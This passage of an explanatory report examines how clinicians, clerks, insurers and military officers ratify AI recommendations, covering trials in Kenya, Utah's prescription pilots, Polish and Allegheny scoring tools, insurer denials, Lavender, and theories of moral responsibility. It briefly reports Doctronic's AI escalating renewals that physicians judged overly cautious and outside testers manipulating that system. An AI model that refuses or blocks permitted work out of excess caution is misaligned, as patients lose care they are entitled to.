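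The physician raters found a treatment error in 34% of visits where AI Consult's last verdict on the treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The colours were informative, but an officer who relied on green would have missed many of the problems the raters found.

#### Coaching officers to respond

At first, many officers clicked past the red alerts. Penda measured this with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one of the AI's final verdicts was still red. The AI also ran in the control group without showing officers its alerts, so Penda could calculate the same rate there. In the first weeks, the rate was about the same in both groups, at 35 to 40%.

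Penda then made the system faster, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches, and told each officer how their rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed at 40% in the control group. The reduction in treatment errors also grew from 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 13% in the main period.

Timing mattered too. Penda had considered checking each record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, officers had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about changing it. Some wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda had to coach them to write during the visit.

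The coaching worked, but the "left in red" rate measures only whether officers cleared the AI's red alerts, right or wrong. An officer who rightly rejected a red alert scored worse than one who followed a mistaken one. Penda's staff had reviewed the alerts and found them generally good, so the pressure to follow them probably helped patients. If the model were less accurate, the same coaching would train officers to accept its mistakes.

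One result suggests that officers learned from the tool. The share of their visits in which the AI's first rating of at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the control group's share stayed between 45% and 50%. Officers were avoiding the problems before any alert appeared. Some of the drop may have come from learning to write notes that the AI would rate well. Still, the result counts against the concern about deskilling that the Polish colonoscopy study raised, and the officers had kept doing their own reasoning throughout.

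#### The randomised trial

Patients did not clearly benefit in the first study. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose officer had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested this more carefully in a separate trial that randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimated odds of failure were instead 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence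 interval included no effect (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08).

The result is compatible with a range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with AI Consult as better than those of officers without it. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, which left little room for better plans to improve that outcome. Deaths and hospital admissions were even rarer, and detecting a modest effect on them would have required more than 100,000 patients.

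Such a tool may matter most in rare cases. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer who credited AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect and said she would otherwise have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but a few such cases would barely change the average result in a trial where most patients had infections.

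The trial also gives unusually direct evidence of how carefully clinicians respond to AI advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's response was clinically justified in only 284 cases.

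At most 232 of the 716 unjustified responses were outright refusals, so at least 484 came from officers who had followed the advice fully or in part. Since most of the advice was good, many of these officers had probably acted on some of it and neglected the rest, as the American physicians in the GPT-5.4 trial did when they left good suggestions out of their plans. A simple count of accepted and rejected alerts would not have shown this. Penda offered no extra incentives for following the advice during the trial, so its results are a better guide than the coached study's to what would happen in an ordinary clinic.

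Researchers know this much about AI Consult because it is part of the medical record. When a doctor asks a general chatbot for advice on her own phone, her employer usually has no log of the answer or of what she did with it, so most evidence comes from surveys. For *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (2024), Blease, Locher and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners early that year. One in five used such tools in their work, and 28% of those had asked for help with possible diagnoses. Use has almost certainly grown since then. Surveys like this also can't establish how carefully the doctors checked the answers.

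### Clinics with nobody to check

At Penda, someone with medical training had examined the patient and could reject the AI's advice. Other clinics don't have such a person for every task. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Radiologists are particularly scarce.

Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe the use of software such as CAD4TB to check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in Tanzania and similar settings. In an early validation in Tanzania, it distinguished people with tuberculosis from others fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.84. This means it would rank a random person with the disease above a random person without it 84% of the time. Its main attraction is that health services can run it in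 remote places with no internet connection and no trained reader.

Suppose a health worker at a clinic sends people for a sputum test when the AI's score for their X-ray is high and sends them home when it is low. She carries out the action and may have the authority to do otherwise. But she can't read an X-ray, so her own judgement of the image would be little better than a guess, even with more time. She could still notice that a man with a low score has been coughing blood for a month, and refer him anyway if the clinic's rules allow it.

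In this setting, the X-ray might go unread without the AI, so an accurate program could save lives even though the human only ratifies its output. Brown and Yamoah are mainly concerned that patients don't know a machine has classified them and have no formal way to ask for a human reading. A false negative is especially dangerous, because the patient goes home untreated and can infect others. Their paper is an argument based on published cases and has no data on patient outcomes, so it can't show how often this occurs.

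They also describe chatbots in Ghana that assess symptoms by mobile phone and suggest whether to seek care. The patient acts on the recommendation with no clinician involved, and has less medical knowledge than any of the clinicians described above.

### Utah's plan to remove the signature

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI is eventually supposed to renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Doctronic, the company running it, needed special permission because the law limits prescribing to licensed professionals. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract that includes safety and privacy protections.

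A patient who wants a prescription renewal confirms his identity online and tells a chatbot which drug he needs. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, asks about his medical history, and then either recommends the renewal or passes him to one of Doctronic's doctors. The system covers about 190 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* lists pain management drugs, ADHD medicines and injectables among the exclusions. The AI can't start a new treatment or change a dose.

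In Doctronic's Utah pilot, a doctor must still approve every prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October. For now, the pilot is a clear example of under-the-loop support. Co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that doctors are in the loop, "but the AI is still doing all the work."

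#### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare reports that, in results the state published in May, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI escalated the other 28% to a physician. The physicians agreed with 69% of these escalations and called the rest overly cautious. Overall, they agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69).

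When the first physician wanted more information before renewing, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases in which the AI recommended it. This process favored approval because second physicians reviewed only the cases that the first had not approved. Their opinions could raise the approval rate but never lower it, and nobody checked whether the first physician had approved a renewal too quickly.

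The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and they judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered. Like the doctor in the invented sepsis case, they could miss a danger that was not on the screen, for instance if the AI had not asked about a new symptom or the patient had forgotten to mention a recent hospital stay. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines this weakness and considers whether the state should require access to the patient's existing health record as a condition of the pilot.

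The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic had rated the cases in which its doctors and the AI disagreed as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. The office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Patients who would otherwise have run out of a medicine could well benefit, but nobody has shown this yet.

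#### What would replace the signature?

The plan reduces the doctor's role in stages. A second company, Nolla Health, started a similar pilot in October for eight acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), Nolla's AI analyses photographs of the patient's face and can write a first prescription, so a patient may receive a drug that no doctor has ever chosen for them.

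| Stage of review | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne treatments) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards, all prescriptions | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Afterwards, a sample | Later patients | Later patients, at least 10%, monthly |

The Doctronic numbers follow the terms that Healthesystems describes, but other accounts differ. Becker's Hospital Review reports that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare says the company will sample only 10% of cases in the second stage. The first difference matters because a total of 250 patients spread over 190 drugs would leave many drugs with only one or two reviewed renewals, or none.

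Even 250 reviews of a single kind of case reveal little about rare errors. If the reviewers found no serious mistake in 250 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (a standard rule of thumb is 3 divided by the number of cases). After Nolla's first 100 patients, the equivalent upper limit would be 3%. Both limits hold only if the reviewers would recognise every serious mistake.

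A doctor who signs each prescription can stop a dangerous one before the patient takes the drug. If she instead reviews a tenth of the prescriptions at the end of the month, she will see about one in ten of the dangerous ones, and by then the patients may have been taking the drugs for weeks. Her review can still reveal a recurring fault in the AI, which Doctronic or Nolla can then correct for later patients.

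Without the signature, patients would depend mainly on the limits that the state and the company set in advance. Doctronic's AI renews only prescriptions that a human originally wrote, excludes the drugs people are most likely to misuse, and refers doubtful cases to a doctor. Pharmacists can also send any renewal to a Doctronic physician. Outside testers found potential vulnerabilities when users tried to manipulate the system, but the state's office concluded that the pilot's guardrails made harm to typical users much less likely.

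Critics doubt that these limits are enough. ABC News reports that 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the program, because medicines can have side effects or interact with each other. The head of the board said that the members had learned of the program from the news. The state kept the program but removed two drugs from the list, and Nolla met the board before its own launch. When an AI handles a renewal, a doctor may lose a chance to notice that the patient no longer needs the drug.

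The referrals are a safeguard only if the AI makes enough of them. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals because its doctors had found many referrals too cautious. That may be sensible, but the doctors' current reviews would then also affect how many patients see a doctor later. If the doctors are approving too readily now, the AI could do the same.

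Nolla's prescriptions will carry a clinician's name even when the AI made the decision and no clinician wrote them. A patient who sees the name could reasonably assume that a person had considered his case.

### Patient benefit and independent judgement

Whether patients benefit from a system is a separate question from how much independent judgement clinicians exercise when using it. The Swedish trial is strong evidence that AI and radiologists together work in screening. But it compared whole procedures, so it can't show whether radiologists found tumours themselves or looked where the AI had put a mark. The officers in Nairobi made their own decisions first and often resisted the AI, yet the randomised trial found no clear effect on treatment failure.

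Penda's silent alerts come closest to showing what clinicians would have done without the recommendation. By the end of the first study, about 40% of visits still had a red verdict when the officer never saw the alerts, compared with 20% when the officer did. Showing the advice therefore changed the AI's verdict in roughly one visit in five. Officers may have made smaller changes in other visits, but AI Consult doesn't seem to have met the first condition for under-the-loop support, which is that the AI settles most cases.

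There is no such figure for Utah, so we can't tell from the 91% agreement how carefully the physicians considered each renewal. Disagreements also need another check before they can be interpreted. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which an AI and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records, and nearly half of the discrepancies turned out to be human errors. In Utah, a second physician examines the renewals that the first did not approve. To learn how reliable the first physician's approvals are, Doctronic would also need someone to decide a random sample of the approved requests without seeing the AI's recommendation, and with access to the patient as well as the AI's notes.

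## What has happened in benefits offices, insurance and military targeting?

A patient in a clinic can at least ask the doctor what the computer recommended. When a benefits office, an insurer or an army decides someone's case, that person seldom knows the AI made a recommendation, so they can't point out a mistake in it. Only the person who carries out the decision, such as a clerk, an insurer's doctor or an officer, can correct it.

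### Job centres in Poland

In 2014, the Polish government began using a computer score to decide what help each unemployed person could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, the score used 24 pieces of data. Eight of them, such as age, gender and disability, came from registration at the job centre. Most of the others came from an interview. Its questions sounded open-ended, but the clerk had to match each reply to a fixed list. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work, for example, had 22 possible answers.

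The score put each person into one of three profiles. People in the first could find work fairly easily and needed little help, and those in the second got most of the resources. The third was for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction. In theory they could also get help, but local offices had little to offer them. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

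Clerks could overrule the computer's choice, but early statistics suggest that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Agreement alone is unlikely to explain this, because clerks who judged each case for themselves would almost certainly have disagreed with the computer more than 1% of the time. A clerk who put everybody in the second profile would have matched it only about 65% of the time.

However, the override rate may overstate the computer's control. Clerks chose which of the listed answers best matched what a person had told them, and AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to meet the person's expectations. A clerk who did this during the interview would have influenced the profile without overriding it. Practice also varied between offices. In many areas the computer effectively decided, while in others its score was only part of a wider assessment.

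Clerks mostly accepted the computer's choice because they lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The government had also given them conflicting instructions, since it wanted staff to have the final say but offices to make more uniform decisions. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* explains that critics of the previous system had complained that it left too much to individual officials, who favoured people with better skills. A clerk who often overrode the score would have brought back the variation that the score was supposed to remove.

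*How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that research on oversight has focused on people's cognitive limitations and neglected their working conditions. It identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as influences on frontline staff. Training clerks to resist automation bias would not have given them more time or made them less afraid of being blamed.

The people being scored had no right to learn how the computer had reached its result, to challenge it or to demand that a human intervene. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* points out that the law named the three profiles, but the method of sorting people into them existed only in the software. Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, obtained the interview questions and scoring rules through freedom of information requests, and had to go to court for some of the information.

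Poland's state auditors found that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. In 2018, the Constitutional Court ruled against the system on the narrower ground that parliament should have specified in law which data it could use. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

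Workers on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation, used a score quite differently. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to estimate whether a child will later be placed outside the home or be the subject of another call. The worker sees one score from 1 to 20 for the family. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

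A technical fault sometimes made the tool use incorrect data, such as a zero where the records contained a nonzero count. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to the end of 2017. They left out calls the law required the county to investigate.

| Calls | Share that workers sent for investigation |
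|---|---|
| Correct score met the "mandatory" threshold, before the county introduced the tool | 58% |
| Correct score met the threshold, after the county introduced the tool | 71% |
| Tool displayed the "mandatory" label | 66% |
| Tool displayed the label, but the correct score was below the threshold | 57% |

The tool influenced the workers, but they rejected about a third of its "mandatory" labels and 43% of the labels that were wrong. Overall, their decisions followed the correct scores, which they couldn't see, more closely than the scores on their screens.

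Call workers were especially good at noticing high-risk families whose scores were too low. When a family's displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, they sent the family for investigation almost 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for other families with displayed scores in that range. The social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the call workers had good reasons for disagreeing with the score. The Nottingham mammogram readers, by contrast, missed more cancers when the AI had marked nothing.

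The call workers probably didn't know anything was wrong with the tool. They had heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct information. If that evidence was alarming, they could act on it regardless of the score.

The study has limits. It counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model should have calculated, which doesn't show whether the child was in danger. Most displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones. Workers still sent 57% of the wrongly labelled families for investigation, although there may have been other reasons to investigate some of them.

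### Why the clerks and the call workers behaved differently

The most important difference is probably information. The call workers had evidence that the score didn't include, and correct versions of data the tool had got wrong. Polish clerks met the people they were assessing, but the interview reduced what they heard to answers on a list, which the computer then scored.

The call workers also had time to inspect the records, while the Polish clerks mostly did not, and the call workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who had always worked with a score, would do as well.

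On paper, the Polish system was easier to override, because a clerk could refuse the result without approval, whereas an Allegheny worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject a "mandatory" label. But Polish clerks who overrode the computer risked having to defend the decision alone later. Needing a supervisor's approval may slow a worker down, but it also means someone else shares the responsibility.

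We can't tell how much each difference contributed, because the two offices also did different work. The Polish profile was the decision, while the Allegheny score measured only one of the things workers had to consider. The Allegheny tool also doesn't seem to meet the first condition for under-the-loop support, because it doesn't appear to have settled most cases. Among calls that met the threshold, the investigation rate rose by only 13 percentage points after the county introduced the tool.

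### Insurance denials

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected some claims. A program called PXDX compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. When they didn't match, a company doctor could sign the denial as part of a batch, without opening the patient's file. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

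ProPublica's report didn't include an override rate, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Cigna disputed the report's conclusions, saying that PXDX was simple sorting software rather than AI, that it helped to pay doctors faster, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody was refused care. Patients could still receive an unexpected bill. Cigna is probably right that matching codes against a list is not AI in the usual sense, but the division of labour was the same. The software picked out the claims to deny, and a doctor made the denials official by signing them. Whether such a signature counts as a medical review is a legal question.

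The case against UnitedHealth, another large American insurer, involves a more sophisticated program, and more of the facts are disputed. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long an older patient would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. An employee with that target has little freedom to act on what she knows about a patient, even if she has plenty of time.

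Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that it used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and cut off care that patients still needed. UnitedHealth denies this, saying that the tool only helps to plan care and that its coverage decisions follow the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed two based on contract law to continue. In early 2026, the case was still in discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence, so no court had decided whether the central allegations were true.

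The lawsuit's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on the share of denials that were reversed when patients appealed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures apply to the same denials, then out of every 1,000 denials, two are appealed, about 1.8 are reversed, and 998 are never tested. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. But with so few appeals, UnitedHealth would rarely find out about its mistakes through them.

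### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation into how Israel had chosen people to bomb in Gaza. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described a program called Lavender that rated how likely each resident was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war.

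One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers also said the army had examined a sample of Lavender's choices and found that about 10% were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that the target was male could reveal only a few of these errors. It would not protect a man with the same name as a militant, or a civil defence worker whose movements resembled a militant's.

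The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine every target independently. The army and the officers agree that Lavender existed and that humans approved the strikes, but disagree about whether its output amounted to a recommendation to kill someone and how carefully people checked it. The officers' testimony is detailed, but the army's records are secret and there is no public figure for how often people overrode Lavender's output.

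### Military decision support in 2025 and 2026

Militaries already use AI decision support. In 2025, NATO bought a version of Maven Smart System, American software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and select targets. In March 2026, during the American air campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said his forces were using AI tools to search large amounts of data in seconds. He added that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot.

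We know that people approve strikes, but not how carefully they review them. Armed forces rarely publish how long officers spend on each recommendation or how often they reject one.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify when they must exercise that judgment, or require a human to approve every strike.

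### Is late approval a weak safeguard?

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a human's last-minute approval is least reliable in war, where people most want it. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one. They can look at how it moves, when it arrived and whether it is near known threats. Santoro argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers could in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, he says, the soldier is relying on intuition while tired and under stress, which is a poor basis for deciding whether to kill someone.

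One objection is that combat is too varied for any model to learn. Santoro replies that a situation too unusual for a model trained on extensive data would probably also defeat one person with a few seconds to decide. He also argues that no method can eliminate both missed threats and attacks on civilians. How much of one risk to accept to reduce the other is a policy question, and he thinks leaders should settle it in advance rather than leave it to each operator. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a change in the pattern of its targets, instead of reconsidering individual strikes.

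Santoro's essay presents no data from operations, but the Patriot shootdown of the F-18 in 2003 supports part of its argument, since requiring a human to act before launch did not prevent it.

The case for the commander's judgement is strongest when the commander knows something that the system doesn't. For example, a patrol may have just reported that a family was getting into the van, and nobody may have entered this into the software. Even a model that could use this information can't do so if it never receives it. Santoro, by contrast, assumes an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses". The Allegheny workers similarly used what callers had told them to correct bad scores. A commander also has to decide whether destroying a target is worth the expected harm to civilians, which depends on the military situation at that moment.

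Both arguments can be right about different officers. An officer with 20 seconds and only the system's own screen adds little protection, but one with other sources, time to use them and permission to refuse could prevent a disaster. Commanders also make important decisions long before anyone approves a strike. According to +972's sources, the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a single low-ranking militant. If so, that decision affected the number of deaths far more than the 20-second checks did.

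### What incident records can show

For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and analysed 1,901 of them in detail. Their coding instructions include a category that matches under-the-loop decision support almost exactly. It covers harms in which the AI produced something like a score or a draft decision and a person then approved it or carried it out, one case at a time. But their results are about whether companies had warned investors of such risks, and they don't report what share of the 1,901 incidents fell into this category. That share would help show how many AI harms passed through a person who could have stopped them.

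Even if they had, the share would not describe the cases above very well. The 1,901 incidents all involve companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which rules out a Polish job centre or the Israeli army. Five technology and car companies account for 76% of the incidents.

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* use a similar category, for systems that suggest a decision to a human who chooses to follow it. Of the incidents that annotators have classified, 82 were in information and communication, 13 in public administration, 7 in finance and insurance, and 2 in defence. The defence count probably understates the harm AI causes in war, because journalists and the public learn about a chatbot's mistakes much more easily than a targeting system's.

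According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), underreporting is so common that a database's count is probably a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm, even if it counts some incidents twice. Some entries also combine several events. One news story about Cigna covered more than 300,000 denials, so the number of incidents is a poor guide to the number of people affected.

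The cause of an incident is often unclear as well. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviewed more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about causes and the extent of harm is unavoidable. This is a particular problem for under-the-loop support, because an editor can't classify an incident correctly without knowing that a person approved the recommendation, or judge whether the person ratified it without knowing what that person looked at. In the Lavender case, the army and its own officers disagree about what the people approving the recommendations looked at.

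Incident databases also leave out errors that people caught. If an Allegheny worker ignores a wrong "mandatory" label and spares a family an investigation, there is no harm to report. Incident counts therefore include some of the cases where human approval failed to prevent harm, but they can't show how often it succeeded.

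## Is the person who ratifies morally responsible?

The Cigna doctors who reportedly signed denials in batches and the Israeli officer who said he approved strikes in about 20 seconds all had formal authority over the outcome, but that doesn't settle whether they deserve blame for it. Philosophers traditionally also require that the person control the act and know what they are doing. Matthias (2004) combines these two conditions in *The responsibility gap*. On his account, people are responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding their action, can freely form a decision, and can choose among suitable alternatives in light of those facts.

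### Control and knowledge in the sepsis case

The doctor who signed for penicillin controlled whether she signed. Nobody forced her, and she could have refused, chosen another antibiotic or gone to the bedside first. Having eleven other patients made these alternatives harder but did not rule them out.

It is less clear that she knew what she was doing. She knew she was ordering a penicillin for a patient who probably had sepsis, but not that the patient was allergic to it or that the AI had never read the letter recording the allergy. The decision was hers if we describe her act as treating sepsis, but not if we describe it as giving penicillin to an allergic patient, which she never decided to do.

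Ignorance is an excuse only if the person isn't to blame for being ignorant. A driver who pulls out without looking can't excuse himself by saying he didn't see the cyclist. Doctors know that some people are allergic to penicillin and that an empty allergy field may mean only that nobody asked, so one could argue that she should have found out. In her defence, she would usually have asked while making the diagnosis, but the AI had already made it. She seems to deserve some blame, but less than a doctor who took a full history and didn't bother to ask about allergies.

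### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias argues that with ordinary machines, control passes from the manufacturer to the user through the operating manual. The manual describes what the machine will do, and someone who uses the machine accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If a man burns down his house with a normal candle, that is his fault, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer.

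Machines that learn upset this arrangement because nobody can fully predict their behaviour. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have foreseen this. Matthias concludes that blaming either of them would be unjust, which leaves a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions of responsibility.

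Matthias also discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in rural areas with no senior pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, which is the remedy that under-the-loop support seems to offer. He dismisses this as a "trivial solution", because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. Hospitals have since started using such machines to save the time of experts they already have. The emergency department had a qualified doctor, who took formal responsibility.

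But Matthias also argues that people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do. The sepsis doctor saw two lines of text based on a record she had not read. If she could not realistically have caught an error, her signature closed the responsibility gap only formally. His argument applies even more directly to the health worker in Tanzania who acts on an AI's reading of an X-ray she can't read herself.

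The argument is much less convincing as an excuse for the developers of the sepsis program. They presumably knew that it could not read scanned images, and it had not learned any strange new behaviour. Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a product without properly advertising its dangers. The case would fit his responsibility gap better if the AI had read the letter and still recommended penicillin, for reasons nobody could reconstruct.

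### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worries that nobody will be responsible, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that people will blame someone anyway, usually whoever was nearest. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation.

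One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes should have replaced the water, but workers had left the valves on those pipes closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed.

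The control room also had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. She objects that this account leaves out the managers, who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe, and the designers, who had not given the operators the readings they needed.

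Like the operators, the sepsis doctor made a bad decision because a display made a dangerous situation look normal. But she had an easy check that they lacked, since the patient was awake and could have told her about the allergy. Calling her a moral crumple zone would be accurate if the hospital blamed her alone, but misleading if it implied she had done nothing wrong.

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The operators also had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain. Who gets blamed can therefore depend on when an accident becomes public, which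 has no bearing on who deserves the blame.

Hospitals can create a crumple zone without meaning to. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. The sepsis doctor had the power and the right aims, but she didn't understand the system well enough to know what it might miss. An employer that asks someone to oversee an AI without teaching them its weaknesses makes them responsible for a job they aren't equipped to do.

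### Tracking and tracing

To say that blame has fallen on the wrong person, we need some idea of who had control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wrote mainly about weapons and agree that having a person in the loop isn't enough.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to do it, so the process behind that person's behaviour doesn't respond to reasons well enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include any machines a person acts through, and then set two conditions for meaningful human control.

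**Tracking** means that the whole system, including the people in it, responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. We can test this by asking how the system would have responded if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but did so by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

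The sepsis program and the doctor together make a similar mistake. They respond to what staff have typed into the allergy field, which usually matches the patient's allergies but didn't here. The program would probably have chosen another drug if a clerk had entered the allergy in the right field, but when that field is empty, a patient with the allergy gets penicillin. If the doctor asked every patient about allergies before signing, that would fix the problem without any change to the software.

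**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where no one meets both conditions, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, and the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

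This could easily happen in a hospital. The developers know the program ignores scanned letters but expect doctors to check for allergies. The doctor knows she is responsible for her prescriptions but believes the program has read the whole file. The developers and the doctor each meet only half of the tracing requirement, so on this theory nobody has meaningful control.

The theory is more useful for finding faults in a system than for dividing blame. One well-informed person in charge of the hospital's software could satisfy the tracing condition, but we would still have to decide how much the doctor was at fault. The tracking condition also requires a judgement about how responsive a system must be, because no real system responds to every relevant fact. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the threshold depends on the context.

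### Does the gap exist, and does it matter?

Several philosophers think Matthias was mistaken. As *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises it, Daniel Tigard's argument is that if we can trace a machine's harm to some human, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, he argues, it would not be fitting to hold anyone responsible, so it is a mistake to demand it.

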